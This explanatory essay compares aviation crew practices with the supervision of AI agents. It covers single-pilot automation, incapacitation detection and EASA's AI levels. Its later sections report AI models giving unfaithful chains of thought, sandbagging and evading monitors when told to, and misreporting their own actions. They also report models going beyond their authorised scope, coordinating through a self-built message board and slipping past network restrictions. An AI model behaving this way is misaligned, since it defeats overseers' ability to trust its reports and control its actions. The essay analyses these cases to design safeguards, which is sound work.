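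Roelen and van Droogenbroeck compare several ways to cover that case. An airline could train a flight attendant as a backup pilot, but the attendant would have to stay in practice, and a cargo flight would have to carry an extra person. An operator on the ground could do the second pilot's work, an approach related to NASA's ground-station tests. If each operator served only one flight, the airline would save nothing and the crew would find it harder to communicate. If operators watched several flights, they could face the same boredom and sudden workload as the pilot on board. Both arrangements need a secure, reliable radio link.

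The remaining option is for automation to take over when the only pilot is incapacitated. It would need to respond fastest during take-off and landing, when the aircraft is close to the ground and a delay of seconds could be fatal. It might have to abandon a take-off, or complete one and then choose an airport and land there. CORDIS, the EU's research database, lists a project called RESPONSE that is developing autonomous systems to support single-pilot flights in this situation.

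### Systems already flying

Merlin Labs, a Boston company, is developing an AI pilot for US military aircraft. FlightGlobal reports that the company has begun flight tests and has a contract to demonstrate operations with a smaller crew on the MC-130J, a transport used by special forces. Siff (2026) reports in *AI Comes to the Cockpit* that the company also intends its Merlin Pilot to help private pilots as a virtual safety pilot, with autonomous flight to follow. A competitor, Reliable Robotics, has demonstrated a system for the Cessna 208B Caravan that automates every phase of flight. These contracts and demonstrations show that the systems can fly and that customers want them, but not how often they would fail in an emergency nobody had planned for.

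The US Air Force and Stanford University have tested a more modest assistant, which runs on an iPad. When something goes wrong, it searches the aircraft's manuals and checklists and offers guidance within seconds. The pilot still diagnoses the problem and flies the aircraft. Twenty-four students at the Air Force's Test Pilot School flew a Learjet 25 with and without the assistant, while the researchers studied their workload, decisions and ability to diagnose ambiguous faults. Stanford used a simulator for cascading failures too dangerous to try in the air.

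The Learjet comparison is well designed because it measures what the assistant adds to a pilot's performance. FlightGlobal reported that Stanford was still analysing the results and planned to publish them in an academic paper. Until then, the trial supports only the claim that pilots can use the assistant in flight. The analysis should also cover any cases where the assistant found the wrong checklist, since a quick wrong answer could be worse than a slow search by hand.

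Emergency autoland has a narrower job, which is to choose an airport and land a small aircraft in an emergency. A passenger can start it by pressing a button, or it can engage itself if it determines that the pilot is unable to fly. In December 2025, a Beechcraft King Air lost cabin pressure after leaving Aspen, Colorado. Garmin's Autoland system engaged automatically and landed the aircraft near Denver. Garmin described this as the system's first complete use in a real emergency.

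The operator, Buffalo River Aviation, said that both pilots had put on oxygen masks and were never incapacitated. They chose to let the system continue, but its automated radio messages told controllers that the pilot was incapacitated. The flight is therefore good evidence that autoland can fly an approach, but not that it can tell whether a pilot is able to. Engaging was still sensible because, after a loss of pressure, the system could not wait to find out which pilots had put on masks.

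### EASA's levels of AI

EASA classifies AI systems by how much they leave to people. A Level 1 system assists a person, for example by finding information or suggesting an action. The Stanford tablet would be at this level. Level 2 is human-AI teaming, which EASA divides into cooperation and collaboration. A cooperating system carries out tasks assigned in advance to help a person reach their goal. A collaborating system shares an understanding of the situation with the person and can renegotiate the plan and the division of work as they go.

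Level 3 is advanced automation, where the AI decides and acts with limited human oversight or none. A machine-learning version of emergency autoland that took over without being asked would be Level 3. The same product could move between levels during a flight if it suggested diversion airports to a healthy pilot and then landed the aircraft after the pilot collapsed. Its manufacturer would have to meet the requirements for the more demanding use.

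EASA's rules do not yet cover an AI that takes a pilot's seat. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the agency published its first proposed AI regulations in November 2025, with general standards for systems that assist or cooperate with people. Public comments closed in March 2026, and as of September EASA had not published its responses. A later proposal will adapt the general standards to particular areas of aviation. In June 2026, EASA extended its concept paper, which is guidance and not regulation, to Level 3 and to systems that learn by trial and error.

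EASA held a competition for aviation AI in the same month as Ryan's report. One of the ten finalists, FOR-DEC AI, helps a crew set out the facts, compare options and identify what remains uncertain. Crews in the A350 experiment followed a similar routine when they found the mistaken diversion airport. FOR-DEC AI's maker, Kairós Aeroespacial, says the pilot still makes the decisions. A lone pilot could use such a system to organise his reasoning, but it would check that reasoning independently only if it could also detect a fact he had left out.

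### The manufacturers, the unions and the regulator

Manufacturers argue that airliners already have enough automation for one pilot to manage long stretches of cruise, with another on board to call if needed. The design aims Airbus listed in 2022 include managing drowsiness and incapacitation, giving more help with system failures and preserving the pilot's responsibilities. This arrangement would also give pilots more opportunities to rest. The savings are less certain. Zon and Roelen expect no economic benefit unless regulators also change the limits on flying time, and they found no sign that regulators intended to.

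A better argument for automation is that it does not share all of a crew's weaknesses. On Helios Airways Flight 522 in 2005, the cabin failed to pressurise and both pilots lost consciousness. The aircraft flew on under autopilot until it ran out of fuel, and all 121 people on board died. Having a second pilot did not help, because both pilots were breathing the same air. An automatic descent might have saved them. This is a reason to add automation to a crew of two, but it does little to justify removing a pilot.

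Pilots' unions argue that the second pilot is a safeguard no machine has matched. According to FLYER, the European Cockpit Association thinks the EASA study has stalled single-pilot airliners for now. In a statement carried in Aviationline's *Single-pilot concept stalls on safety grounds for now*, IFALPA, the international pilots' federation, says the study validates pilots' concerns but is not a final verdict. Unions also have jobs to protect, so their case needs support from other sources.

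US accident records from 1980 to 1989 show 51 cases in which a pilot on a scheduled airline flight became incapacitated, and each time the other pilot recovered the aircraft safely. On charter and other on-demand flights, 32 incapacitations led to 32 deaths, all in single-pilot operations. These figures exaggerate the difference a second pilot makes, because charter aircraft differ from airliners and an illness that ends in a crash is more likely to enter the records.

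Roelen and colleagues estimate the chance that a pilot aged 55 to 64 becomes suddenly and completely incapacitated at no more than about one in a million per flight hour. If two such pilots fell ill independently, the chance of losing both in the same hour would be about one in a trillion (0.000001 × 0.000001). Shared causes such as bad air or contaminated food make the real risk higher. An automated replacement would have to work nearly every time a pilot collapsed, though it would not have to match the one-in-a-trillion figure.

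EASA wants manufacturers to develop the new technology in two-pilot cockpits first. In the longer term, it envisages a "Smart Cockpit" that reduces workload and monitors the crew's alertness, which might support smaller crews once its safety benefit is proven. This order makes sense, because the second pilot can catch the system's mistakes while the manufacturer counts them. But the manufacturer has to count the errors the system caught by itself separately from those the second pilot caught, because a good record for the whole cockpit would not show that the system could manage without the second pilot.

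### An incapacitated or hostile pilot

The case for letting a machine take command is strongest when the pilot cannot fly or intends to crash, and CRM-A makes its exception to the pilot's authority for these cases. Shively and colleagues also suggest milder steps. If a pilot leaves the flight plan without a plausible explanation, the automation could first contact air traffic control or the airline.

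The machine must detect incapacitation before it can respond to it. *Pilot Medical Monitoring* (Brokaw, Reston and colleagues, 2022), a review for the FAA, sets out what sensors would have to monitor if there were no second pilot to watch. Cameras can track the eyes and a wristband can measure the pulse, but sunglasses, poor light and arm movements interfere with them. According to Roelen and colleagues, a sensitive detector raises many false alarms, while one set to avoid them may not report a problem until a pilot has been asleep or dead for several minutes. Privacy law and pilots' objections may also rule out some medical sensors.

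Sudden illness is so rare that false alarms could easily outnumber real ones. Roelen and colleagues cite a rate of up to 0.45 medical incapacitations per million flight hours. (Roelen and van Droogenbroeck give a rate ten times lower from the same original study.) Suppose a detector raises a false alarm once every 10,000 hours. Even at the higher rate, in a million hours it would raise 100 false alarms and detect at most 0.45 real cases, so only about one alarm in 220 would be real. For half its alarms to be real, it could raise only one false alarm every 2.2 million hours. That is one a year across 550 airliners flying 4,000 hours each.

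Milder impairment is far more common. Pilots in the EASA survey reported noticing subtle incapacitation in a colleague about twice per 1,000 flight hours, more than 4,000 times the rate of medical incapacitation. The survey did not define the term, and the answers probably include many pilots who were just very tired. A drowsiness detector would therefore have many real cases to find, but most would call for a conversation or a rest, not for a machine to take the controls.

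The harm from a false detection depends on how the machine responds. If it wakes a resting colleague, she loses some sleep and is groggy for a while, and after enough false alarms she may respond more slowly to a real one. If it takes control from a healthy pilot during a landing, it could cause the crash it was built to prevent. In cruise, the system can first ask the pilot to respond, which takes a healthy pilot a second or two, and take over only if he doesn't. Waiting too long is also dangerous, since Simons (2025) warns that a lone pilot who suddenly loses consciousness may be unable to wake the other in time. Just above a runway, there may be no time to ask the pilot before taking over.

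A hostile pilot can answer every question correctly. In March 2015, the first officer of Germanwings Flight 9525 locked the captain out of the flight deck and set the autopilot to descend to 100 feet over the French Alps. The crash killed all 150 people on board. A heart monitor would not have revealed his intent, but a computer could have compared the selected altitude with the height of the mountains. Rejecting commands to descend below the terrain does not require knowing the pilot's intent, and it would protect equally against an honest mistake.

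Even if the system kept the aircraft clear of the mountains, a hostile pilot could still shut down the engines or dump fuel. Stopping him altogether means locking him out, which requires much better evidence. When Sullenberger descended toward the Hudson River without engine power, he was low over a city, far off his flight plan and heading for a place with no runway. A system that used only his flight path might have classified him as incapacitated or hostile and turned toward an airport the aircraft could not reach. It would have had to recognise that both engines had failed and that the river was his best option. A pilot in such an emergency may also be too busy to give the "plausible explanation" expected under CRM-A.

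A healthy pilot needs an override in case the detector is wrong, but a hostile pilot would use it too, so a lockout should require someone else to confirm or cancel it. With two pilots on board, the other pilot could do this if she could get into the flight deck. On a single-pilot flight, someone on the ground would have to decide, but they would see less of the situation and might lose the radio link. The aircraft would then need a rule for what to do if no answer came. Near terrain, it could pull up and return control once clear, as the F-16's system does. At a safe height, it could hold its course and keep calling for help while it still had enough fuel to reach an airport.

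## Where the comparison with a crew member fails

CRM assumes that every colleague wants the aircraft to land safely, which was not true of the Germanwings first officer. It also assumes that colleagues have to answer for their mistakes, may hesitate to contradict a superior, report honestly on their own work, have a known minimum of skill, and work at roughly the same pace as everyone else. Pilots usually meet these conditions, but AI systems often do not.

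*Identifying Requirements for Effective Human-Automation Teamwork* (Joe, O'Hara and colleagues, 2014) compared seven principles of good human teams with what automation could do in the control room of a nuclear power plant. It concluded that many of the principles do not apply well to automation. Some of its reasons are out of date, because automation then exchanged information only in fixed formats, whereas an AI agent can now hold a conversation. But a machine still has nothing at stake in the outcome. In 2022, the National Academies still considered it unclear whether models of human teams suit teams that include AI.

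### Accountability and a shared stake

A captain has final authority partly because he is accountable for the result. He can lose his licence, and he could die in a crash. These risks give him a reason to check the fuel when nobody is watching and to accept a correction that embarrasses him.

An AI system has no licence to lose and is in no danger. Joe and colleagues write that people can give automation the authority to act but remain responsible themselves. They add that automation does not try harder when someone appeals to the team. A captain who tells a tired first officer that he is relying on her may get closer attention from her for the next hour. Different wording may also change a language model's output, but it doesn't give the model a stake in the flight.

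An AI system's lack of shared danger probably matters less than its lack of accountability. Flight dispatchers work well with crews although they stay on the ground, and US rules make them jointly responsible with the captain for planning a flight. Being in danger also did not make the captain of Flight 173 attend to his fuel. Accountability is harder to replace, because organisations use it to decide who should have the last word.

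Making a person answer for what the agent does is a remedy only if that person can control it. Madeleine Elish, an anthropologist who studied accidents with automation, uses the term "moral crumple zone" for someone who takes the blame for a system they barely control. Suppose a manager has to approve 1,000 payments a day that an agent has prepared. Even if she does nothing else for eight hours, she has about 29 seconds for each. Her signature makes her responsible on paper, but she doesn't have time to check the invoices.

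A firm could instead hold her responsible for decisions she has time to make, such as which suppliers the agent may pay, how much, and how many payments she samples. The developer would be responsible for defects in the model, and the firm's directors for choosing to use it. Aviation already divides responsibility this way, as the NTSB did among the crew, Boeing and Asiana after Flight 214.

### Contradicting the machine

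CRM teaches junior pilots to speak up because many of them are afraid to. Shively and colleagues assumed that automation would have no such fear, and asked how to make sure the pilot listens to it. A first officer can get a distracted captain's attention by touching his shoulder or changing her tone of voice, and they wondered what the machine's equivalent would be. A sycophantic language model may give way much as a timid first officer would, but it does so because of how it was trained, so teaching it confidence as CRM teaches pilots would not help.

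The harder task may be getting people to contradict the AI. Skitka's students followed a computer's instructions even when their own gauges contradicted them, although the computer had no rank. Research on advice suggests that such deference is common but easily lost. Jennifer Logg and colleagues found in 2019 that people gave more weight to the same advice when they thought it came from an algorithm than from a person. Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues found in 2015 that people who saw an algorithm make mistakes tended to avoid it afterwards, even when it had outperformed a human forecaster. A new user might therefore trust an AI agent too much until its first obvious mistake, and too little after that.

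Correcting a machine may cause less trouble than correcting a crew member, partly because a machine cannot take offence. A first officer who corrects a captain may have to fly with him for the rest of the week. A clerk who corrects an AI agent risks nothing from the agent, though her employer, who paid for it, might ask why she keeps overruling it.

Suppose an employee overrules a payments agent 20 times in a month and is right five times. Each time, a colleague spends ten minutes checking, which costs $10. Each wrong payment would have cost $2,000, so the firm has spent $200 to save $10,000. A supervisor who noticed only the 15 needless checks would tell her to stop. Firms should therefore extend the airlines' promise of no reprisal to people who overrule an AI agent.

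People may also stay silent because they no longer know enough to object. Joe and colleagues describe a study by Emilie Roth and John O'Hara of power plant crews who practised emergencies with a new computer system. The system collected the data and tracked the crew's place in the emergency procedure, so the supervisor could run the procedure almost alone. The operators at the control boards had little to do except carry out occasional requests. To the surprise of both the designers and the plant's staff, these operators lost track of the procedure and were unsure what they should be doing, so they could hardly have challenged a wrong step.

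Those operators needed to do enough of the work themselves to follow what was happening, even if the computer could do it faster. A promise of no reprisal would not have helped them.

### Good faith and honest reporting

CRM is a way to correct honest mistakes. Shively and colleagues note that crews do much of their screening for bad intentions as they meet and brief each other. A dispatcher learns much less about an AI agent's intentions from a briefing, because the agent may describe the plan perfectly and then depart from it. The National Academies write that teammates need aligned goals but concede that the meaning of alignment is unclear. Team members can have different goals, provided these do not conflict.

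CRM also relies on people admitting their errors. NASA has collected confidential reports from pilots since 1976, and the FAA generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that pilots report promptly. These policies encourage pilots to report errors they might otherwise hide for fear of punishment. An AI agent that gives a false account of its work has no licence to protect, so a promise of leniency would not make its account more accurate.

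Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers monitor this text for signs of misbehaviour. It resembles a pilot thinking aloud, but it can leave out what determined the answer. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models sample questions in which the correct answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, including when it was wrong. They gave plausible reasons for their choices and almost never mentioned the pattern.

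Researchers at Anthropic ran a similar test on newer models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They added hints to questions and looked at cases where the hint had changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Both models are now old, and using a hint that points straight to an answer takes little reasoning, so such omissions might be rarer in tasks that a model has to work through. People also misreport their reasons, as when Mosier's pilots "remembered" signs that had not been there. But AI developers use the chain of thought to detect sabotage, whereas no airline relies on a pilot's inner monologue for that.

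OpenAI's *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) reported that chain-of-thought monitoring had become less effective. Astra had more control than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, over what it wrote in its chain of thought, and was less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers instructed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on an evaluation without being detected, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors during sabotage tasks. Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks* notes that OpenAI researchers co-wrote a 2025 paper calling the chain of thought a valuable but "fragile" way to monitor AI agents.

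These results mainly show what Astra can do when someone tells it to hide. OpenAI found that Astra was better than Sol at respecting security boundaries and staying within its authorised scope. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour. OpenAI also saw no evidence that Astra concealed messages in ordinary-looking text. This is encouraging, but if the flags depended partly on the chain of thought, some of the decrease could come from misbehaviour that the monitors missed. OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to audit a model beyond reading its chain of thought.

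Other researchers worried more about later models. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes alarm over looped transformers, which run calculations through the same layers several times before writing anything. The experts feared that competitors would copy and extend the technique until nobody could read a model's reasoning, though they did not necessarily think it had made Astra harder to monitor. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company to lead work on an industry standard.

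Later that month, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that, in OpenAI's own tests, the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor and sometimes described its own actions inaccurately. It also tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking back. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that the model sometimes used outside tools or services even when this could be unsafe.

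The new model was also better at finishing complex tasks. Developers had been trying to stop AI agents from giving up too early, and Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was difficult to keep an agent within its scope while letting it push through obstacles. An agent trying to finish a job can mistake a refused permission for the same kind of obstacle as an expired link, even though someone restricted its access on purpose.

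The equivalent in a crew would be a first officer who changes the route without asking and then leaves the change out of his report. A captain could brief him again or refuse to fly with him. OpenAI did something like refusing, so the case also shows that testing before release can catch the problem, though not how often testing misses it.

The problem has appeared in models from more than one developer. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute documented 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during cybersecurity tests. Most came from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two involved GPT-5.6 Sol. These counts can't show which model was more likely to overstep without the number of attempts each made. Models in these tests are also told to break into systems, so the rate in office work could be much lower.

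An agent's report can be wrong without any intent to mislead. If training rewarded reports that looked complete, the agent might leave out a failed step for that reason alone. A captain who suspects an omission can ask the first officer, but asking the agent produces another answer from the same source. The dispatcher therefore has to check a log the agent cannot edit.

### Uneven competence

Shively and colleagues explain that pilots have a reasonable idea of a new colleague's skill because they all train to a common standard. A licensing examiner sees only a sample of what a pilot can do, but the sample is informative because human skills tend to be correlated. For example, a pilot who lands well in a strong crosswind can almost certainly land in calm air.

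An AI system can do well on a hard task and fail on one that looks easier. Suppose a job has ten equally common kinds of task. A person gets 95% of each kind right. An AI system gets nine kinds entirely right and half of the tenth, so it also averages 95%. If an examiner tests three kinds chosen at random, the AI system has a 70% chance of avoiding its weak one and getting a perfect score.

Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues studied this unevenness in 2023 with 758 consultants at BCG, some of whom used GPT-4. They called the boundary of what the model could do a "jagged technological frontier". On tasks within it, consultants who used GPT-4 worked faster and produced better results. On a task chosen to fall outside it, they were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer than consultants without the model. Current models could probably handle that task, but consultants may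 well still struggle to tell which harder tasks are beyond a model.

Pilots' abilities are uneven too. The trainee on Flight 214 was a qualified captain who had never flown that kind of approach in a real 777. Aviation allows for this by requiring a separate rating for each type of airliner, and an organisation could similarly rate its AI agents by task. An agent might have permission to process domestic invoices but not foreign ones. A model update would suspend that permission until the agent passed the tests again.

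Task ratings are harder to apply to an agent that chooses its own steps. An airline can list nearly everything a pilot has to do, but an agent processing a domestic invoice might find a contract in Japanese attached and decide to translate it. Today's AI agents keep trying to perform well in unfamiliar circumstances, an ability that Joe and colleagues said people have and automation generally lacks. But the translation may look as competent as the rest of the agent's work, so the manager cannot tell that the agent was not tested on this task.

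### Many fast agents

A pilot monitoring one colleague can hear every callout. CNA's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that in August 2026, about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering work on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time. The agents made more than a billion decisions that month, or about 370 a second. If people spent ten seconds checking each decision, Anthropic would need about 17,000 full-time checkers.

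Anthropic instead uses an automated monitor to screen every action before the agent carries it out. According to CNA, the monitor blocked about one decision in 47,000, or roughly 21,000 in the month. Another system examines the agents' work afterwards. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that this second system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and that about 50 of the most urgent cases reach a person.

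These are Anthropic's own figures, and they do not show how many harmful actions the monitors missed. A low rate of blocked actions could mean that the agents behaved well or that the monitor rarely detected anything. If the monitor is a language model, it may make the same mistakes as the agents. Planting known violations among the agents' actions would help distinguish these possibilities.

Even on a single project, an AI system can produce more work than a person can check. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that Claude delivered more than 800 software fixes in April 2026, which the engineer in charge estimated would have taken a person four years. A reviewer who did nothing else that month would have had about 13 minutes for each fix (22 eight-hour days divided by 800). An automated reviewer can help, but in a retrospective analysis, Anthropic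 found that one based on Claude would have caught only about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website.

Air traffic controllers also direct many fast-moving machines, and operators in NASA's ground-station experiment handled up to 30 aircraft. But each of those aircraft had its own pilots, and controllers can limit how many enter their airspace. AI agents can also coordinate with each other in ways nobody planned. Axios reports that OpenAI agents that breached systems during testing had built their own message board. Briefing each agent separately would not reveal the messages they then exchanged.

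Supervising thousands of agents is more like running a large department than commanding an aircraft. The supervisor can set limits on spending, require separate approval for risky actions and closely review a sample of the agents' work. CRM is still useful for the few cases that reach her, where she has time to ask questions and the agent can explain what it found.

### Which practices carry over

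Joe and colleagues did not consider the differences between people and automation a "showstopper". They proposed using the same principles where a machine can do what a human teammate does, and achieving the same result another way where it cannot. The table applies this approach to the main CRM practices.

| CRM practice | Verdict | With an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Briefing | Keep | The agent explains the plan back and answers a case the briefing did not cover. |
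| Voicing a concern | Keep | The agent gives one reason that the user can check. |
| Handover | Keep | The agent or person taking over confirms it, and the other keeps the task until then. |
| Stopping on request | Keep | The agent stops without debating the order, and a separate control can cut off its tools. |
| Assertiveness training | Change | The organisation trains people to contradict the AI and protects those who do. |
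| Mutual monitoring | Change | Software screens every action, and people examine samples and serious cases. |
| Cross-checking | Change | The checkers use different evidence and record their answers separately. |
| Relying on a licence | Change | The organisation approves each kind of task and tests again after an update. |
| Final authority | Change | A named person answers for limits and decisions that she has time to control. |
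| Admitting errors | Different safeguard | A log that the agent cannot edit records what it did. |
| Staying within a role | Different safeguard | Access limits block actions outside the task. |
| Assuming good faith | Different safeguard | Outside auditors test the system and examine its developer's records. |

The practices to keep don't depend on the agent having a stake in the result. A back-brief can reveal that an agent has misunderstood the rule about Cheyenne, whether or not the agent cares about the flight, though a back-brief can't show that the agent will follow the rule.

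Access limits are useful because they do not require the agent to be honest or to judge its own competence, but they can fail. Digital Trends describes an agent that got through a gap in OpenAI's network restrictions. The company then stopped the affected training run. Strict limits also delay useful work. OpenAI kept a significant number of internal workloads involving Astra and other cybersecurity models paused until it could move them to more secure systems, starting with safety research.

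An invoice agent needs much simpler limits. If the payment system allows only payments under $5,000 to approved suppliers, the agent cannot pay a stranger or send $50,000 by mistake. It can still pay an approved supplier $4,000 for goods that never arrived, so the firm has to keep checking payments against deliveries.

Outside auditors can check things that a user cannot, such as how a model behaved in the developer's own tests. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to its employees'. They could compare the company's published claims with its internal records, but they would also need the time and expertise to find what matters in a billion decisions a month.

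An earlier review shows what such access can provide. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic invited METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to examine internal data and interview staff. METR concluded that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year before. It reviewed the pace of development, not whether agents kept to their instructions. Anthropic redacted much of the supporting detail. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this would make METR's work harder for others to check, but argued that publishing the detail could help competitors go faster. Unlike METR, which was invited, the NTSB has legal power to investigate a crash without the airline's agreement.
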